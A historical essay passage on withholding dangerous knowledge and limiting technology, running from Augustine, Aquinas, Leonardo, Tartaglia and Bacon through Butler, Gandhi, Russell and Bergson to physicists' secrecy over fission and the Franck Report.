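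On his way home from Chu, Mozi passes through Song in the rain and tries to shelter in a gateway. The gatekeeper, who does not know that Mozi has saved the city, refuses to let him in.

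## Dangerous knowledge and withheld inventions, from Aquinas to Bacon

The ancient writers asked people to hold back from pleasure, vengeance and conquest, and in one story from using a well-sweep. Few of them thought that wanting to know something could be a fault. Christian theologians thought it could, mostly because they worried about harm to the inquirer's own soul. By the sixteenth century, some inventors were withholding their work because of what other people would do with it.

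### Curiosity and the lust for domination

Augustine, in *The Confessions of St. Augustin*, written around 400, describes curiosity as a temptation "cloaked under the name of knowledge and learning". People seeking pleasure look for beautiful sights, sweet smells and soft things, but curious people will also try the opposites, just to find out what they are like. They crowd round a mangled corpse although it makes them turn pale. Augustine includes magic in this kind of curiosity, along with the study of nature when people want only to know. He no longer went to the circus to watch a dog chase a hare, but he admits that a chase in open country could still distract him from serious thought.

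When Augustine complains about watching a hare, he is worried about his own mind, like the gardener in the *Zhuangzi*. His complaint does not show that any discovery endangers other people, but his remarks on power come closer to doing so. In *The City of God*, which he began a few years after the Goths sacked Rome in 410, he accuses the Romans of being ruled by a lust for domination (*libido dominandi*) while they ruled the nations. He also retells the story of a pirate whom Alexander the Great had captured. When Alexander asked what he meant by terrorising the sea, the pirate answered that he was doing what Alexander did to the whole world, but was called a robber because he had one small ship, while Alexander was called an emperor because he had a fleet.

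Augustine condemns the desire to dominate, not the fleet, and that desire would be just as sinful in a man with no ship. Near the end of the book he marvels at human inventiveness, listing poisons, weapons and siege engines beside medicine, farming and navigation. He thinks even the destructive inventions show how rich a mind God gave human beings.

### Aquinas on the desire to know

Thomas Aquinas turned such remarks into a theory around 1271, in his survey of Christian teaching, the *Summa Theologiae*. Aristotle had left the love of learning out of temperance, but Aquinas includes it, partly by quoting Aristotle's statement that everyone naturally desires knowledge. In New Advent's *Question 166. Studiousness*, an English text of the relevant part, he reasons that temperance keeps natural desires from becoming excessive. The body naturally desires food and sex, and the soul naturally desires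 to know, so the desire to know also needs a virtue to moderate it. He calls this virtue studiousness, treats it as a subordinate part of temperance, and names curiosity as the opposing vice.

Aquinas thinks studiousness both restrains the desire for knowledge and overcomes reluctance to study, though he considers restraint more essential. He is answering the objection that the virtue seems to belong to people who study hard. People have contrary inclinations, he says, because the soul wants knowledge but the body dislikes the trouble of learning. By this standard, a chemist lacks studiousness if she never tests her weedkiller because she cannot be bothered, or if she cannot stop herself from testing it.

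Aquinas holds that knowledge of the truth is good in itself, and bad only through some result, as when people take pride in it or use it to sin. The desire for it, however, can go wrong in several ways. New Advent's *Question 167. Curiosity* has his list, with illustrations mostly from the Bible and earlier Christian writers:

| Fault in the desire to know | Illustration |
|---|---|
| Studying in order to feel proud | People who explore the physical world and fancy that they live in the heavens |
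| Studying in order to sin | People who have taught their tongues to lie |
| Neglecting a study that is one's duty | Priests who read stage plays instead of the gospels |
| Learning from a forbidden teacher | People who ask demons about the future |
| Studying creatures without relating the knowledge to God | People whose curiosity stops at perishable things |
| Studying what is beyond one's ability | People who search into things too high for them and fall into error |

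An objector in Aquinas's text argues that knowledge comes from God and makes people more like God, so no amount of it can be bad. Aquinas agrees that knowledge is good, but replies that people can still misuse a good thing or want it in the wrong way. He also calls the study of philosophy lawful and commendable, so he is not asking scholars to stop studying nature.

Nearly everything on the list concerns the inquirer's own motives, duties and abilities. Someone who studies poisons to poison people is guilty of curiosity, but a competent and devout chemist who foresees that strangers will misuse her discovery may have none of these faults. Aquinas comes nearer to her case two questions later, where he says that craftsmen sin if they make things that nobody can use without sin, such as idols. Making swords and arrows is not sinful, because people can use them well or badly. But if people mostly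 misuse the products of a craft, the ruler should remove it from the city. The craft is still not wrong in itself, so craftsmen can practise it without sin until the ruler stops them.

### Leonardo's diving apparatus

Leonardo da Vinci made his own decision to withhold an invention. In *The Notebooks of Leonardo da Vinci*, he says he has a method of staying underwater for a long time but will not describe it, "by reason of the evil nature of men". He thought they would use it for assassinations at the bottom of the sea, by sinking ships with the people on board. The note comes from the Codex Leicester, a set of papers about water that he compiled largely in Florence between 1504 and 1508. According to Museo Galileo's *Water as Microscope of Nature*, the same sheet deals with how fish swim and how people might float, swim on their backs and escape whirlpools.

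Leonardo was willing to share other methods, in which the diver breathes through a tube whose mouth is held above the water by air sacks or cork. He calls these "not dangerous", presumably because the float gives the diver away. He had therefore investigated the version that allowed a secret attack, and withheld only that version from publication. This is a more careful kind of restraint than refusing to discuss diving at all. But it left readers with methods that work only in shallow water, because water pressure makes it very hard to breathe through an open tube more than a metre or so down.

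It is difficult to judge how much Leonardo gave up, because he did not describe the method and it may not have worked. He published none of his notebooks, so keeping one more secret required little effort. He did not object to weapons in general, since in the early 1480s he had drafted a letter offering cannon and armoured vehicles to Ludovico Sforza, the ruler of Milan. His word "assassinations" suggests that his concern was killing by stealth.

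### Tartaglia and the wolf

Niccolò Tartaglia, a mathematician from Brescia, left a fuller account of withholding his work and then changing his mind. In 1531 a gunner in Verona asked him how high to point a cannon for the longest shot. Tartaglia had never fired a gun, but he worked out that the barrel should be at 45 degrees. In a letter translated in Valleriani's *Metallurgy, Ballistics and Epistemic Instruments* (2013), he describes how two gunners tested this the following year for a bet. One fired at 45 degrees and his shot went 1,972 perches, while the other fired at 30 degrees and reached 1,872.

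Tartaglia then went much further. He studied how a gun's range changes with the barrel's elevation, how to calculate all its ranges from a single shot, and how to hit the same place at two different elevations. He also looked into incendiary mixtures. He meant to perfect the gunner's art, but one day he decided that this was cruel and deserved heavy punishment from God. It would harm his neighbours and might even destroy the human species, especially Christians, because they were always at war. He had experienced war as a boy, when French soldiers wounded him during the sack of Brescia in 1512. He tore up and burned his calculations. He still remembered the work, but he says he told nobody, either for friendship or for reward, although many people asked.

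The letter is the dedication of his *Nova Scientia*, a book on gunnery. He addressed it to the Duke of Urbino, who commanded the Venetian forces, and dated it 20 December 1537. That year the Ottoman sultan Suleiman went to war with Venice and besieged Corfu. Tartaglia writes that he now sees "the wolf" trying to enter the flock and all the shepherds agreed on defence, so it no longer seems right to keep this knowledge hidden. He will teach it to every Christian, in writing and in person, to help them attack the wolf and defend themselves. He also deeply regrets having stopped his work, because by now he would have found more valuable things.

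His reasons for stopping still held despite the Ottoman threat. Better gunnery would still kill people, and Christian princes would still fight one another. But the threat changed who would be weakened by his silence. While he was thinking of wars among Christians, silence denied the same advantage to both sides. Once he expected an attack from outside, it seemed to weaken only his own side, because the sultan's gunners had not burned any of their own work. They also had no way of knowing about his sacrifice, so even in a stag hunt they could not have reciprocated.

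Tartaglia seems to have meant the burning as relinquishment, but it became a moratorium of about five years, with an end condition he had not foreseen. If he had considered what he would do if Venice were attacked, he might have locked the papers in a chest instead. Physicists who wanted to withhold results on nuclear fission in 1939 faced the same difficulty, with Germany as the threat.

His change of mind also had effects beyond the war with the Ottomans. Mozi's disciples had taken defensive equipment to one threatened city, but Tartaglia's mathematics would help anyone with a cannon. His book could reach the Christian princes whose wars had troubled him, and new printings appeared until 1606. But he kept two of the five planned books, on firing tables and incendiaries, out of print and offered their contents only in manuscript or by word of mouth, "because of several reasons" that he does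 not give.

We have only Tartaglia's word for all of this, in a letter to a general whose favour he wanted, and saying that he had burned dangerous secrets was a good way to advertise them. He also kept secrets for less noble reasons, as in 1539, when he made the mathematician Girolamo Cardano swear not to publish his method for solving cubic equations, which was useful in contests with rivals. Burning his papers could not have made the 45-degree rule secret again, because the gunners at Verona had already seen it win a bet.

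### Bacon's case for power over nature

In *Novum Organum* (1620), Bacon argued that people had been far too timid about investigating nature. He was Lord Chancellor of England at the time, but he ranked inventors above statesmen. In aphorism 129 of the first book, he noted that the ancients gave inventors divine honours and founders of cities and empires only heroic ones. He thought this was right because a political reform benefits one place for a few ages and seldom comes without violence, whereas a discovery can benefit everyone for all time "without causing harm or sorrow to any".

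Bacon then ranks three kinds of ambition. He calls the desire for power within one's own country vulgar. The desire to extend one's country's power over other people is more dignified but just as greedy. The desire to extend the human race's power over the universe is wholesome and noble, and it depends entirely on the arts and sciences, because people can command nature only by obeying it. The first two are plainly forms of what Augustine called the lust for domination. Bacon hopes to keep the third innocent by directing it at things instead of people.

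Bacon briefly dismisses the objection that people might misuse the arts and sciences. He argues that people can also turn wit, courage, strength, beauty, wealth and even light to bad purposes. Once human beings recover the right over nature that God left to them, he says, "sound reason and true religion" will govern how they use it.

The comparison shows that the possibility of misuse alone is not enough to condemn a discovery, but the goods on Bacon's list differ greatly in how much damage one bad person can do with them. In the same aphorism he names three inventions that had changed the world: printing, the magnetic compass and gunpowder. Gunpowder is hard to square with his claim that discoveries bring sorrow to nobody. Humanity also never holds power as a single body. Tartaglia offered his discoveries to the Duke of Urbino, so in practice the third ambition can easily end up serving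 the second. Bacon relied on true religion to govern the use of power, but Catholics and Protestants disagreed about which religion was true, and that dispute had helped start the Thirty Years' War two years before his book appeared.

Elsewhere in the book Bacon argues that the new science would be worth attempting even on a faint hope, because people who try and fail lose only a little labour, while those who don't try give up the chance of an immense good. If *p* is the chance of success, *B* the benefit and *c* the value of the labour, trying is worthwhile whenever *pB* is greater than *c*, and an immense *B* makes that likely even when *p* is small. But Bacon leaves out the possibility that people succeed and the result does great harm. With a chance *q* of a harm *H*, *pB* has to be greater than *c* + *qH*, and *H* may be as large as *B*.

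Bacon also had to answer some clergymen who feared that deep inquiry into nature would repeat the sin of Adam and Eve, who lost paradise by eating from a tree of knowledge. In the preface to *The Great Instauration*, the larger project to which *Novum Organum* belongs, he replies that Adam already had natural knowledge when he innocently named the animals. Adam fell because he proudly wished to judge good and evil for himself, so that he could stop obeying God. At the end of *Novum Organum*, Bacon adds that the Fall cost human beings both their innocence and their dominion over nature, but that religion can partly restore their innocence, and the arts and sciences can partly restore their dominion.

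On this reading, Genesis does not forbid chemistry, but chemistry does not provide the knowledge of good and evil, which Socrates in the *Charmides* had found missing from every other skill. Bacon saw some of the danger. In the same preface he warns readers not to seek knowledge for profit, fame or power, and tells them to govern it by charity. He also says that the lust for power made the angels fall and the lust for knowledge made man fall, which is close to what Augustine and Aquinas had taught.

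### The secrets of Salomon's House

Bacon's *New Atlantis*, an unfinished story published after his death in 1626, describes scientists who practise restraint. European sailors reach Bensalem, an unknown island in the Pacific, where thirty-six fellows run a research institution called Salomon's House. Its purpose is to discover the causes of things and extend human power as far as possible. The fellows have engines more violent than the greatest European cannon, new kinds of gunpowder, fires that burn in water and boats that travel under it. One of them tells the narrator that they meet to decide which inventions to publish and all swear an oath to conceal the rest. They sometimes reveal a concealed invention to the state, but they keep others secret even from it.

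Like Leonardo, the fellows continue their inquiries but withhold some results from publication, though they decide together and bind themselves by oath. Bacon does not say what makes an invention fit to conceal. *The New Atlantis of Francis Bacon*, a modern commentary, reads the oath as covering whatever might be harmful, and credits the fellows with scrupulously weighing the consequences of new inventions. This is a natural reading, but secrecy might also give Bensalem an advantage, since twelve of the fellows sail abroad posing as people from other nations to collect books and experiments, and the island shares very little in return.

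Keeping inventions from the state makes some sense, since a ruler is more likely than most people to want a better gunpowder. But Bacon mentions nobody who checks the fellows' judgement. Protagoras's division of labour would let everyone share in deciding how to use an invention, but in Salomon's House the experts decide that too, and the public may never learn of the decision.

Unlike Tartaglia, the fellows also face no approaching enemy that might make them reconsider, because they know a great deal about other countries while staying unknown to them. The story breaks off just after one of the fellows gives the narrator permission to publish everything he has heard.

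## Arguments for limiting machines, 1872 to 1932

The fellows of Salomon's House judged one invention at a time. By the late nineteenth century, steam engines, railways and factories had changed daily life so much that writers began to argue about machinery as a whole, and about whether people could still give it up.

### Butler's case against the machines

Samuel Butler's satirical novel *Erewhon* (1872) describes a remote country whose people have destroyed most of their machines. The narrator, a young English sheep farmer, first suspects this when his pocket watch horrifies them. Some four centuries earlier, a scholar's treatise, *The Book of the Machines*, had convinced the country that machines would one day replace human beings. After years of quarrelling over a kind of mangle that washerwomen used, the people agreed to destroy everything invented in the previous 271 years, and they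 banned new inventions.

The scholar argues that anyone who saw the earth when it was a hot round ball would have thought it impossible for consciousness to come out of it. Consciousness came anyway, so machines could still develop more of it even though they have little now. Machines also develop far faster than animals do. He supposes that conscious beings have existed for twenty million years, compares this with how far machines have come in the last thousand, and adds that the world may last another twenty million. He fears the speed at which machines are changing rather than any existing machine, and he admits that the ones he wants to destroy are harmless in themselves.

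Although people build the machines, the scholar thinks competition makes it difficult to stop, because anyone who fails to adopt a better machine falls behind a rival who does. Allan Dafoe's argument about military and economic competition follows the same reasoning. Dependence on machines makes stopping harder still. Steam has let the population grow beyond what people could feed without it, and many stokers, miners and coal merchants already spend their days looking after engines. The scholar warns that "our bondage will steal upon us noiselessly and by imperceptible approaches", so no single step will alarm anyone.

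The scholar therefore wants people to act while they still can. He expects that giving up steam suddenly would cause anarchy, and compares it to doubling the population without any more food. But he thinks the harm from giving up machines will grow the longer people wait, and that if they refuse to accept it, they will eventually rank as far below machines as animals now rank below people.

Much of this argument works even if no machine ever becomes conscious, because competition and dependence are enough to make a technology hard to abandon. Consciousness matters to the further claim that machines will become our masters. To support that claim, the scholar infers, on weak grounds, that things which change quickly will keep changing until they have minds.

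The scholar also argues weakly that this would be bad. Some of his fellow citizens expect to live comfortably under the machines, as horses and dogs live under people. He replies only that the thought horrifies him, just as it would horrify him to learn that his remote ancestors were not human. Butler admired Darwin and believed that our remote ancestors were not human, so the comparison weakens the scholar's argument.

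In the novel, a civil war over the country's decision kills half the population. The anti-machinists defeat the machinists, but only by using every known improvement in weapons and inventing several more. Their victory prevents the machinists from using machines, so the machinists do not give them up through their own restraint.

### Machines as limbs

A second Erewhonian writer answers that machines are extra limbs that people keep outside their bodies, not a rival species. A spade lengthens the arm, a pocket-book extends the memory, and a train is a seven-leagued foot that five hundred people can own at once. The writer calls man a "machinate mammal" and thinks destroying his machines would amount to amputation. The writer's only serious worry is that machines will make life so easy that human bodies degenerate.

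Butler had published both views in a New Zealand newspaper, in articles reprinted in his *Canterbury Pieces*. In the 1865 article on limbs, he adds that the rich have far more limbs than the poor, which makes the Rothschilds, the banking family, the most astonishing organisms the world has seen. The joke points to a gap in the theory, because a stoker does not own the engine he feeds. It is therefore hardly his limb, and he may have good reason to fear it even if it has no will of its own.

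Readers have disagreed about how far Butler was joking. In his first article, from 1863, he calls for "war to the death" against every machine. He adds that if this is impossible, our slavery has already begun. But being unable to give something up does not make people its slaves, since they cannot give up food either. In the same article, he pictures future machines as superior to people in self-control, free from greed, jealousy and impure desires. Aristotle would have called such beings temperate rather than continent. The scholar in the novel doubts that it will ever be safe to rely on a machine's moral sense.

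In a letter to Darwin, *From Samuel Butler 11 May 1872*, Butler called the theory "obviously absurd" and said he had first developed it "for mere fun". He had put it in the novel to show how easily a little ingenuity can make an absurd claim plausible. His concealed target was *The Analogy of Religion* (1736), in which Bishop Joseph Butler defended Christianity by comparing it to the order of nature.

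This was an apology to a man he did not want to offend, so he may have overstated the joke. But Butler's prefaces to *Erewhon* support the same reading. In the second edition he complained that no reviewer had spotted which book he was parodying. In 1901 he wrote that his second newspaper article, which treated machines from a different point of view, had led him to a theory of life that he believed to be "quite sound".

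Others take the warning more seriously. Rekveld, in *Darwin among the machines*, reports that the historian Lewis Mumford thought only the call to destroy the machines should be read with skepticism. Taylor and Dorin (2018), in *Past Visions of Artificial Futures*, think that Butler struggled with the question throughout his career and came to fear that machines were parasites on people. Atmore (2014), in *Notes on the argument-structure of Samuel Butler's 'Book of the machines'*, reconstructs the scholar's arguments and finds that some of them conflict. For example, the scholar claims in one place that a railway engine exercises free will when it breaks down, and in another that even its driver has no free will.

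Butler almost certainly did not want anyone to smash machines. His scholar's argument can still be judged on its merits, and the part about dependence is more convincing today than Butler seems to have expected.

### Gandhi on ruling oneself

Mohandas Gandhi hoped that people would stop wanting machines, whereas the Erewhonians got rid of theirs by law and war. In *Indian Home Rule*, a dialogue better known by its Gujarati title *Hind Swaraj*, Gandhi (1909) answers an impatient reader who wants to expel the British from India but keep their kind of army and industry. Gandhi says this reader wants the tiger's nature without the tiger. *Swaraj* means self-rule, and he thinks a nation can have it only if its people first rule themselves. He writes that to observe morality is "to attain mastery over our mind and our passions", and he thinks Indians who drove out the British without gaining this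 mastery would still not be free.

Gandhi argues that machinery is dangerous because it feeds desires that have no natural end. In his account, God deliberately limited how far people could travel by the way he built their bodies, and people at once looked for ways around the limit. This puts Gandhi at odds with Butler's second writer, who saw a train as a splendid new foot.

Gandhi also claims that India had already made the right choice by rejecting machinery. Indians kept the same plough and the same cottages for thousands of years, and "it was not that we did not know how to invent machinery". In his account, their forefathers saw that people who set their hearts on such things would become slaves and lose their moral fibre, so they chose not to invent them. If this is true, it is one of the largest cases of restraint in history. But Gandhi offers no evidence that anyone made such a decision,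 and centuries later it is hard to tell whether people refused an invention or never thought of it.

Gandhi's account of how the arrangement lasted is more useful. He says India had no "life-corroding competition", because each person followed his own trade at a fixed wage. Without rivals, nobody had to adopt a machine to keep up. However, a weaver's son who had to weave was not really restraining himself, and the arrangement did not protect India from foreign competition. Gandhi himself blamed Manchester's mills for almost wiping out Indian handicrafts.

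Gandhi later softened his position. *Gandhi on machinery*, a collection of his remarks, includes a 1919 statement that India had room for both mills and handlooms, and that a spinning wheel is a miniature mill. In 1924 he told a questioner that he objected to the craze for machinery, not to machinery as such. He said people went on saving labour until thousands were out of work and starving.

Gandhi made an exception for the Singer sewing machine, which he thought its inventor had devised out of love for his wife. When the questioner pointed out that making it would require a factory with power-driven machinery, he replied that the state should own such factories. *Hind Swaraj or Indian Home Rule*, a later edition of the book, records him as saying that the aim should be to save the individual's labour and that the motive should not be greed.

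This test differs from the one he used in 1909, when he argued that machines corrupt the people who want them. That argument applies as much to a sewing machine as to a train, since people can want either. The later argument is about who gains from a machine and who loses their living. It is easier to apply because unemployment can be measured.

Gandhi did not mind the inconsistency. In a 1933 note printed at the front of *Hind Swaraj or Indian Home Rule*, he told readers who found two of his statements in conflict to choose the later one. But he never dropped the older ideal. Mainstream Weekly quotes him as saying in 1945 that he stood by what he had written about railways, but that it applied to an ideal state which people might never reach. Until then, he said, they should use railways as little as possible, but not treat giving them up as a duty.

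### Tagore's reply

By the 1920s Gandhi was asking every Indian to spin on the *charkha*, the hand spinning wheel. The poet Rabindranath Tagore declined, and the chemist Prafulla Chandra Ray publicly reproached him for it. Tagore answered in September 1925 with the essay *The Cult of the Charkha*. *Great Debates Tagore vs Gandhi* reprints it with Gandhi's response.

Tagore feared that setting a whole nation to the same task would produce a deathlike sameness. He thought that turning a wheel all day dulls the mind, and that India could not escape poverty by working with its hands and neglecting science. Gandhi worried about machines that take away work, but Tagore thought that much of that work should be taken away. He believed science had moral value because it used natural forces to do the drudgery that people had been doing.

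He also objected to how the movement was spreading. People were taking up the wheel on blind faith, he wrote, because a man of undoubted moral earnestness had told them to. The criticism was shrewd because it held Gandhi to his own standard. If self-rule means governing one's own mind, a person who gives up mill cloth because the Mahatma says so has not achieved it.

Gandhi (1925), in *The Poet And The Charkha*, replied to Tagore that he had asked nobody to abandon their calling. He wanted thirty minutes of spinning a day, as a sacrifice that would join rich and poor in a common interest. He accepted that machinery had come to stay but said it must not displace necessary human labour. An improved plough was a good thing, he wrote, but if one man could plough all of India with a single invention and control the harvest, millions would starve. His reply largely answers the charge of sameness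 but does less to answer the charge of blind faith. Gandhi (1921) had already conceded that danger in *A Great Sentinel*, where he welcomed an earlier essay by Tagore as a wholesome reminder that workers must not impose authority.

### Haldane's Daedalus and Russell's Icarus

The biologist J. B. S. Haldane had fought in the First World War, which showed Britain what industrial science could do to soldiers. His talk to a Cambridge society, *Daedalus or Science and the Future* (Haldane, 1923), begins with a battle of 1915 in which the shells seem to matter more than the men. He then recalls watching a new star flare up over India, and wonders whether beings near the star had carried out too successful an experiment with radioactivity. He also mentions Butler's vision of people as parasites on machinery, which he calls even more horrible.

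Haldane nevertheless wanted science to continue and predicted that it would. Capitalists would protect researchers who made them money, and rival nations would not give up the advantages that research brought. He looked forward to cheap wind power and to children grown outside the womb. He thought people always greet such inventions with disgust and then get used to them.

He argued that the dangers would force people to improve. In his view, applied science magnifies injustices until nobody can bear them, and then ordinary people put an end to them. Moral progress is so difficult, he argued, that we should welcome anything that makes it the only alternative to destruction.

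The philosopher Bertrand Russell, who had gone to prison for opposing the war, disagreed. In *Icarus or The Future of Science*, Russell (1924) says that long experience of statesmen and governments has made him sceptical, and he fears that "science will be used to promote the power of dominant groups", not to make people happy. In the Greek myth, Daedalus taught his son Icarus to fly, and Icarus died of his own rashness. Russell thought the same might happen to whole populations.

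Russell argues that science helps people in power achieve their purposes, whatever those are. In his view, it has given nations more power to indulge their collective passions, the strongest of which are hatred and rivalry towards other groups, without giving anyone more self-control or kindness. Bacon had hoped that sound reason and true religion would govern humanity's power over nature, but Russell saw that governments held that power.

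He applied this to Haldane's field. If biologists learned to control temperament through the glands, rulers could make their subjects docile. A secret society of physiologists could save the world by kidnapping all its rulers and injecting them with benevolence, but the physiologists would first have to inject themselves, because otherwise they would prefer to win titles and fortunes by making recruits more ferocious.

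Haldane and Russell differed most over what happens as conditions get worse. Haldane expected suffering to provoke reform. Russell's example of the glands suggests that it might not, because the same science that magnifies an injustice can also weaken people's ability to resist it. Events soon gave both views some support. In 1925 governments agreed at Geneva not to use poison gas in war, which fits Haldane's hope, but many reserved the right to use it in retaliation.

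Haldane thought scientists should not hold back, and Russell did not recommend that they do. Russell's only solid hope was that one group, perhaps the United States, would come to dominate the world, and that its rule would gradually grow into an orderly world government. He was not sure that he wanted this, and wondered whether the collapse of civilisation might be better. The remedy is bleak, and it fits poorly with the argument he had just made that nobody should trust dominant groups.

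### Bergson on the enlarged body

The French philosopher Henri Bergson agreed that human power had outgrown human character, but he thought character could catch up. In the last chapter of *The Two Sources of Morality and Religion* (1932), he treats tools as artificial organs, much as Butler's second writer had. He argues that machines running on coal and oil have enormously extended humanity's body, but the soul has not grown with it and is now too small to fill this body and too weak to guide it. The enlarged body, he says, is waiting for a larger soul. After the Second World War, the theologian Romano Guardini and other writers also complained that moral capacity lagged behind power.

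Bergson's larger soul is one guided by an open morality, which extends to all humanity, rather than a closed morality, which binds people to their own group and prepares them to fight others. He thought that nature gave people closed morality, and that open morality comes from exceptional individuals, whom he calls mystics, who love all human beings and act on that love. Others follow their example because they find it attractive, without being compelled. This addresses Russell's complaint, since the passions he feared are those of closed groups.

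Bergson wanted to keep machines. He argued that mystics need them, because people struggling to get enough to eat have little attention left for anything higher. He complained that industry had served luxury while millions went hungry. He wanted it to put farming first, and people to simplify their lives with as much frenzy as they had put into complicating them.

He thought such a reversal likely because societies tend to pursue one aim to excess and then turn to its opposite, as Europe had gone from medieval asceticism to seeking comfort. He based this sweeping law on very few examples, but he denied that history is fated. He blamed human choices, rather than anything inherent in machines, for the direction invention had taken.

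Bergson's remedy depended on saints, and he knew that nobody can arrange for one to appear, so he offered substitutes. One was psychical research, which he hoped might convince people that they would survive death and so make them care less for pleasure. Another was an international body that would deal with the causes of war, including overpopulation and the scramble for markets and raw materials. He had worked for the League of Nations and knew its limits. He thought time was short because science was moving so fast that one country might soon have a secret means of annihilating another.

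An engineer could not use any of this to decide which machine to leave unbuilt. Bergson closes the book by saying that humanity lies groaning, half crushed under the weight of its own progress. He says it must first decide whether it wants to go on living, and then whether merely living is enough or whether to make the further effort required by a universe he calls a machine for making gods. Chevalier remarks in *Bergson et les sources de la morale* that hurried readers go straight to these lines and judge the book by them.

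## Physicists and nuclear weapons, 1939 to 1954

Bergson feared in 1932 that one country might soon have a secret means of annihilating another. By early 1939 a few physicists thought they knew how to make such a weapon. Over the next fifteen years, some of them tried to hold back from publishing their research or from building or using nuclear weapons, but they usually found that other people made the decision.

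Late in 1938, chemists in Berlin split the nuclei of uranium atoms by bombarding them with neutrons, particles found in most nuclei. This splitting, called fission, releases energy. If it also releases neutrons that split more nuclei, a chain reaction can follow. If each fission causes two more, about eighty rounds can split a kilogram of uranium. Whether a bomb was possible therefore depended heavily on how many neutrons each fission released.

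### Szilard's attempt to stop publication

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian refugee, had been thinking about chain reactions since 1933. *Scientists with a secret* (Weart, 1976) describes how he proposed in 1935 that nuclear physicists in a few friendly countries share dangerous results only with one another. He predicted that many people would think this premature until it was "too late to take any action".

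When Szilard raised the matter again at Columbia University in January 1939, Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist there, answered "Nuts!" Fermi doubted that fission would release enough neutrons to sustain a chain reaction. Both men thought they were being cautious, Fermi by playing down a remote possibility and Szilard by assuming it was real and taking precautions.

On 2 February Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot-Curie, whose group in Paris was working on the same problem. In his reminiscences, printed in *The Intellectual Migration*, Szilard remembered proposing that nobody should publish if fission turned out to release neutrons. According to Weart, Szilard wrote more vaguely that some such step might be needed and that he would send a cable if his colleagues agreed on one. Fermi also wrote to Joliot-Curie two days later but did not mention secrecy. No cable came, and in March the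 Paris group published their finding that fission does release neutrons.

The Columbia physicists had independently found the same thing, and estimated about two neutrons per fission. German troops had just occupied most of what was left of Czechoslovakia. Szilard and another Hungarian, Edward Teller, argued for keeping the results secret, and Fermi reluctantly accepted the majority's wish. On 31 March their friend Victor Weisskopf cabled Paris to propose that physicists send papers to journals as usual, to prove who had made each discovery first, but that the journals delay printing them. Laboratories in America, England, France and Denmark would exchange the results privately. Two prominent British physicists and a group in Washington promised support.

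Joliot-Curie's group declined to join the pact. He disliked secrecy on principle, and he and his colleagues thought nuclear power was much closer than a bomb. They needed credit for their discoveries to raise money for nuclear power. They found it hard to believe that everyone would keep the pact, which was unprecedented and, as far as they knew, the project of two refugees. They also expected copies of the papers to reach Germany anyway, and a mistaken press report had led them to think that Americans had already published the main result.

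Apart from the dislike of secrecy, these were mostly worries that others would not cooperate, as in a stag hunt, where each hunter depends on his partners. If ten laboratories each have a 95 per cent chance of keeping quiet, the chance that all ten will is only about 60 per cent. Weart thinks the French would have found the plan more plausible if Fermi or Bohr had written to them about it.

On 22 April the French published an estimate of three to four neutrons per fission. In Britain the physicist George Thomson decided to warn his government, and in Germany scientists wrote to the education ministry and the War Office. Szilard's plan had nearly succeeded, and its failure helped start the German research he feared.

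Self-censorship worked better a year later, in 1940. Fermi and Herbert Anderson found that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, which made it suitable as a moderator, the material in a reactor that slows neutrons so that a chain reaction can continue. Fermi lost his temper when Szilard asked him to keep the figure secret, but he kept it secret after a senior colleague made the same request. German scientists measured carbon's absorption wrongly, gave up on it and turned to deuterium, a rare form of hydrogen they never obtained enough of. That summer, as France fell, the physicist Gregory Breit persuaded American journals to send him papers on fission before printing them. His committee held back the sensitive ones and promised their authors eventual credit.

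Breit needed only American editors to cooperate, and the war had made them willing. But his committee did not ask anyone to stop doing research. Keeping results from Germany protected an American lead, and so made it easier for the United States to build the bomb first.

### Rotblat leaves Los Alamos

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist working in Britain, helped build the atomic bomb for a reason that would hold only as long as Germany might get one. *Leaving the Manhatten Project* (Miller, 2005) quotes a 1985 article in which Rotblat says he convinced himself that only the threat of retaliation could stop Germany from using such a weapon. He never imagined that the Allies would use theirs, even against the Germans. In 1944 he joined the Manhattan Project, the American-led effort to build the bomb, at its laboratory in Los Alamos.

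Rotblat soon doubted that Germany could build a bomb, but stayed in case its scientists found a shortcut. The biography *Joseph Rotblat* quotes him as saying that he resigned when he learned, towards the end of 1944, that the Germans had given up long before. In *The Early Days of Pugwash*, he dates the practical end of the German project to as early as 1942, which would mean that fear of a German bomb drove the work for about two years after that project had all but ended.

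In *Retrospective*, Holdren calls Rotblat the only scientist to leave the project on moral grounds. The same news about Germany removed everyone else's original reason for working on it, but by then they had other reasons to continue. Rotblat recalled in his 1985 article that the most common was scientific curiosity about whether the calculations were right.

Joseph Rotblat's resignation could not stop a project as large as the Manhattan Project, but it might have made his colleagues reconsider. Pugwash History's *Rotblat* (2009) recounts that the authorities accused him of spying and forbade him to tell the other scientists why he was leaving. His colleagues could not follow his example because they did not know his reasons.

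### The Franck Report

By June 1945 Germany had surrendered and the bomb was nearly ready. On 1 June an advisory committee recommended that the American government use the bomb against Japan as soon as possible and without warning. Ten days later seven scientists at the project's Chicago laboratory, including Szilard, argued against this. They knew they had no authority over the decision, and addressed their report to the people responsible for it.

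Franck, Hughes and colleagues (1945), in *The Franck Report, June 11, 1945*, expected an arms race to begin no later than the morning after the world first saw the weapon. They argued that other countries already knew the basic science and that the United States could not monopolize the world's uranium. They thought rivals might overcome the American head start in three or four years and draw level in eight to ten. A larger stockpile would not make American cities safe, they argued, because an enemy who feared being outgunned would be tempted to strike first.

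They argued that if countries could agree to control nuclear weapons, a surprise attack would destroy the trust an agreement needed, so the United States should first demonstrate the bomb in a desert or on a barren island. If no agreement was possible, they thought even a demonstration might be a mistake, because it would bring other countries into the race sooner. A delay would keep those countries uncertain and lengthen the American lead.

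The case against a surprise attack therefore did not depend on optimism about the Russians. But the two possibilities called for opposite policies, since the United States could not both demonstrate the bomb publicly and keep it secret. Franck and colleagues said little about what would happen in the war with Japan in the meantime. They doubted that the first bombs would break Japan's will or ability to resist, so they may have underestimated the harm that following their advice would do. Japan surrendered within days of the second bomb, but historians dispute how far the bombs caused the surrender, because the Soviet Union entered the war against Japan in the same week.

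On 16 June 1945 a panel of senior project scientists, including Fermi and J. Robert Oppenheimer, the director of Los Alamos, advised that they could propose no demonstration of the bomb likely to end the war. The United States bombed Hiroshima on 6 August and Nagasaki on 9 August. *What If Truman Hadn’t Ordered the H-bomb Crash Program?* (Wellerstein, 2012) finds little sign that anyone with the authority to use the bomb agonised over it beforehand.

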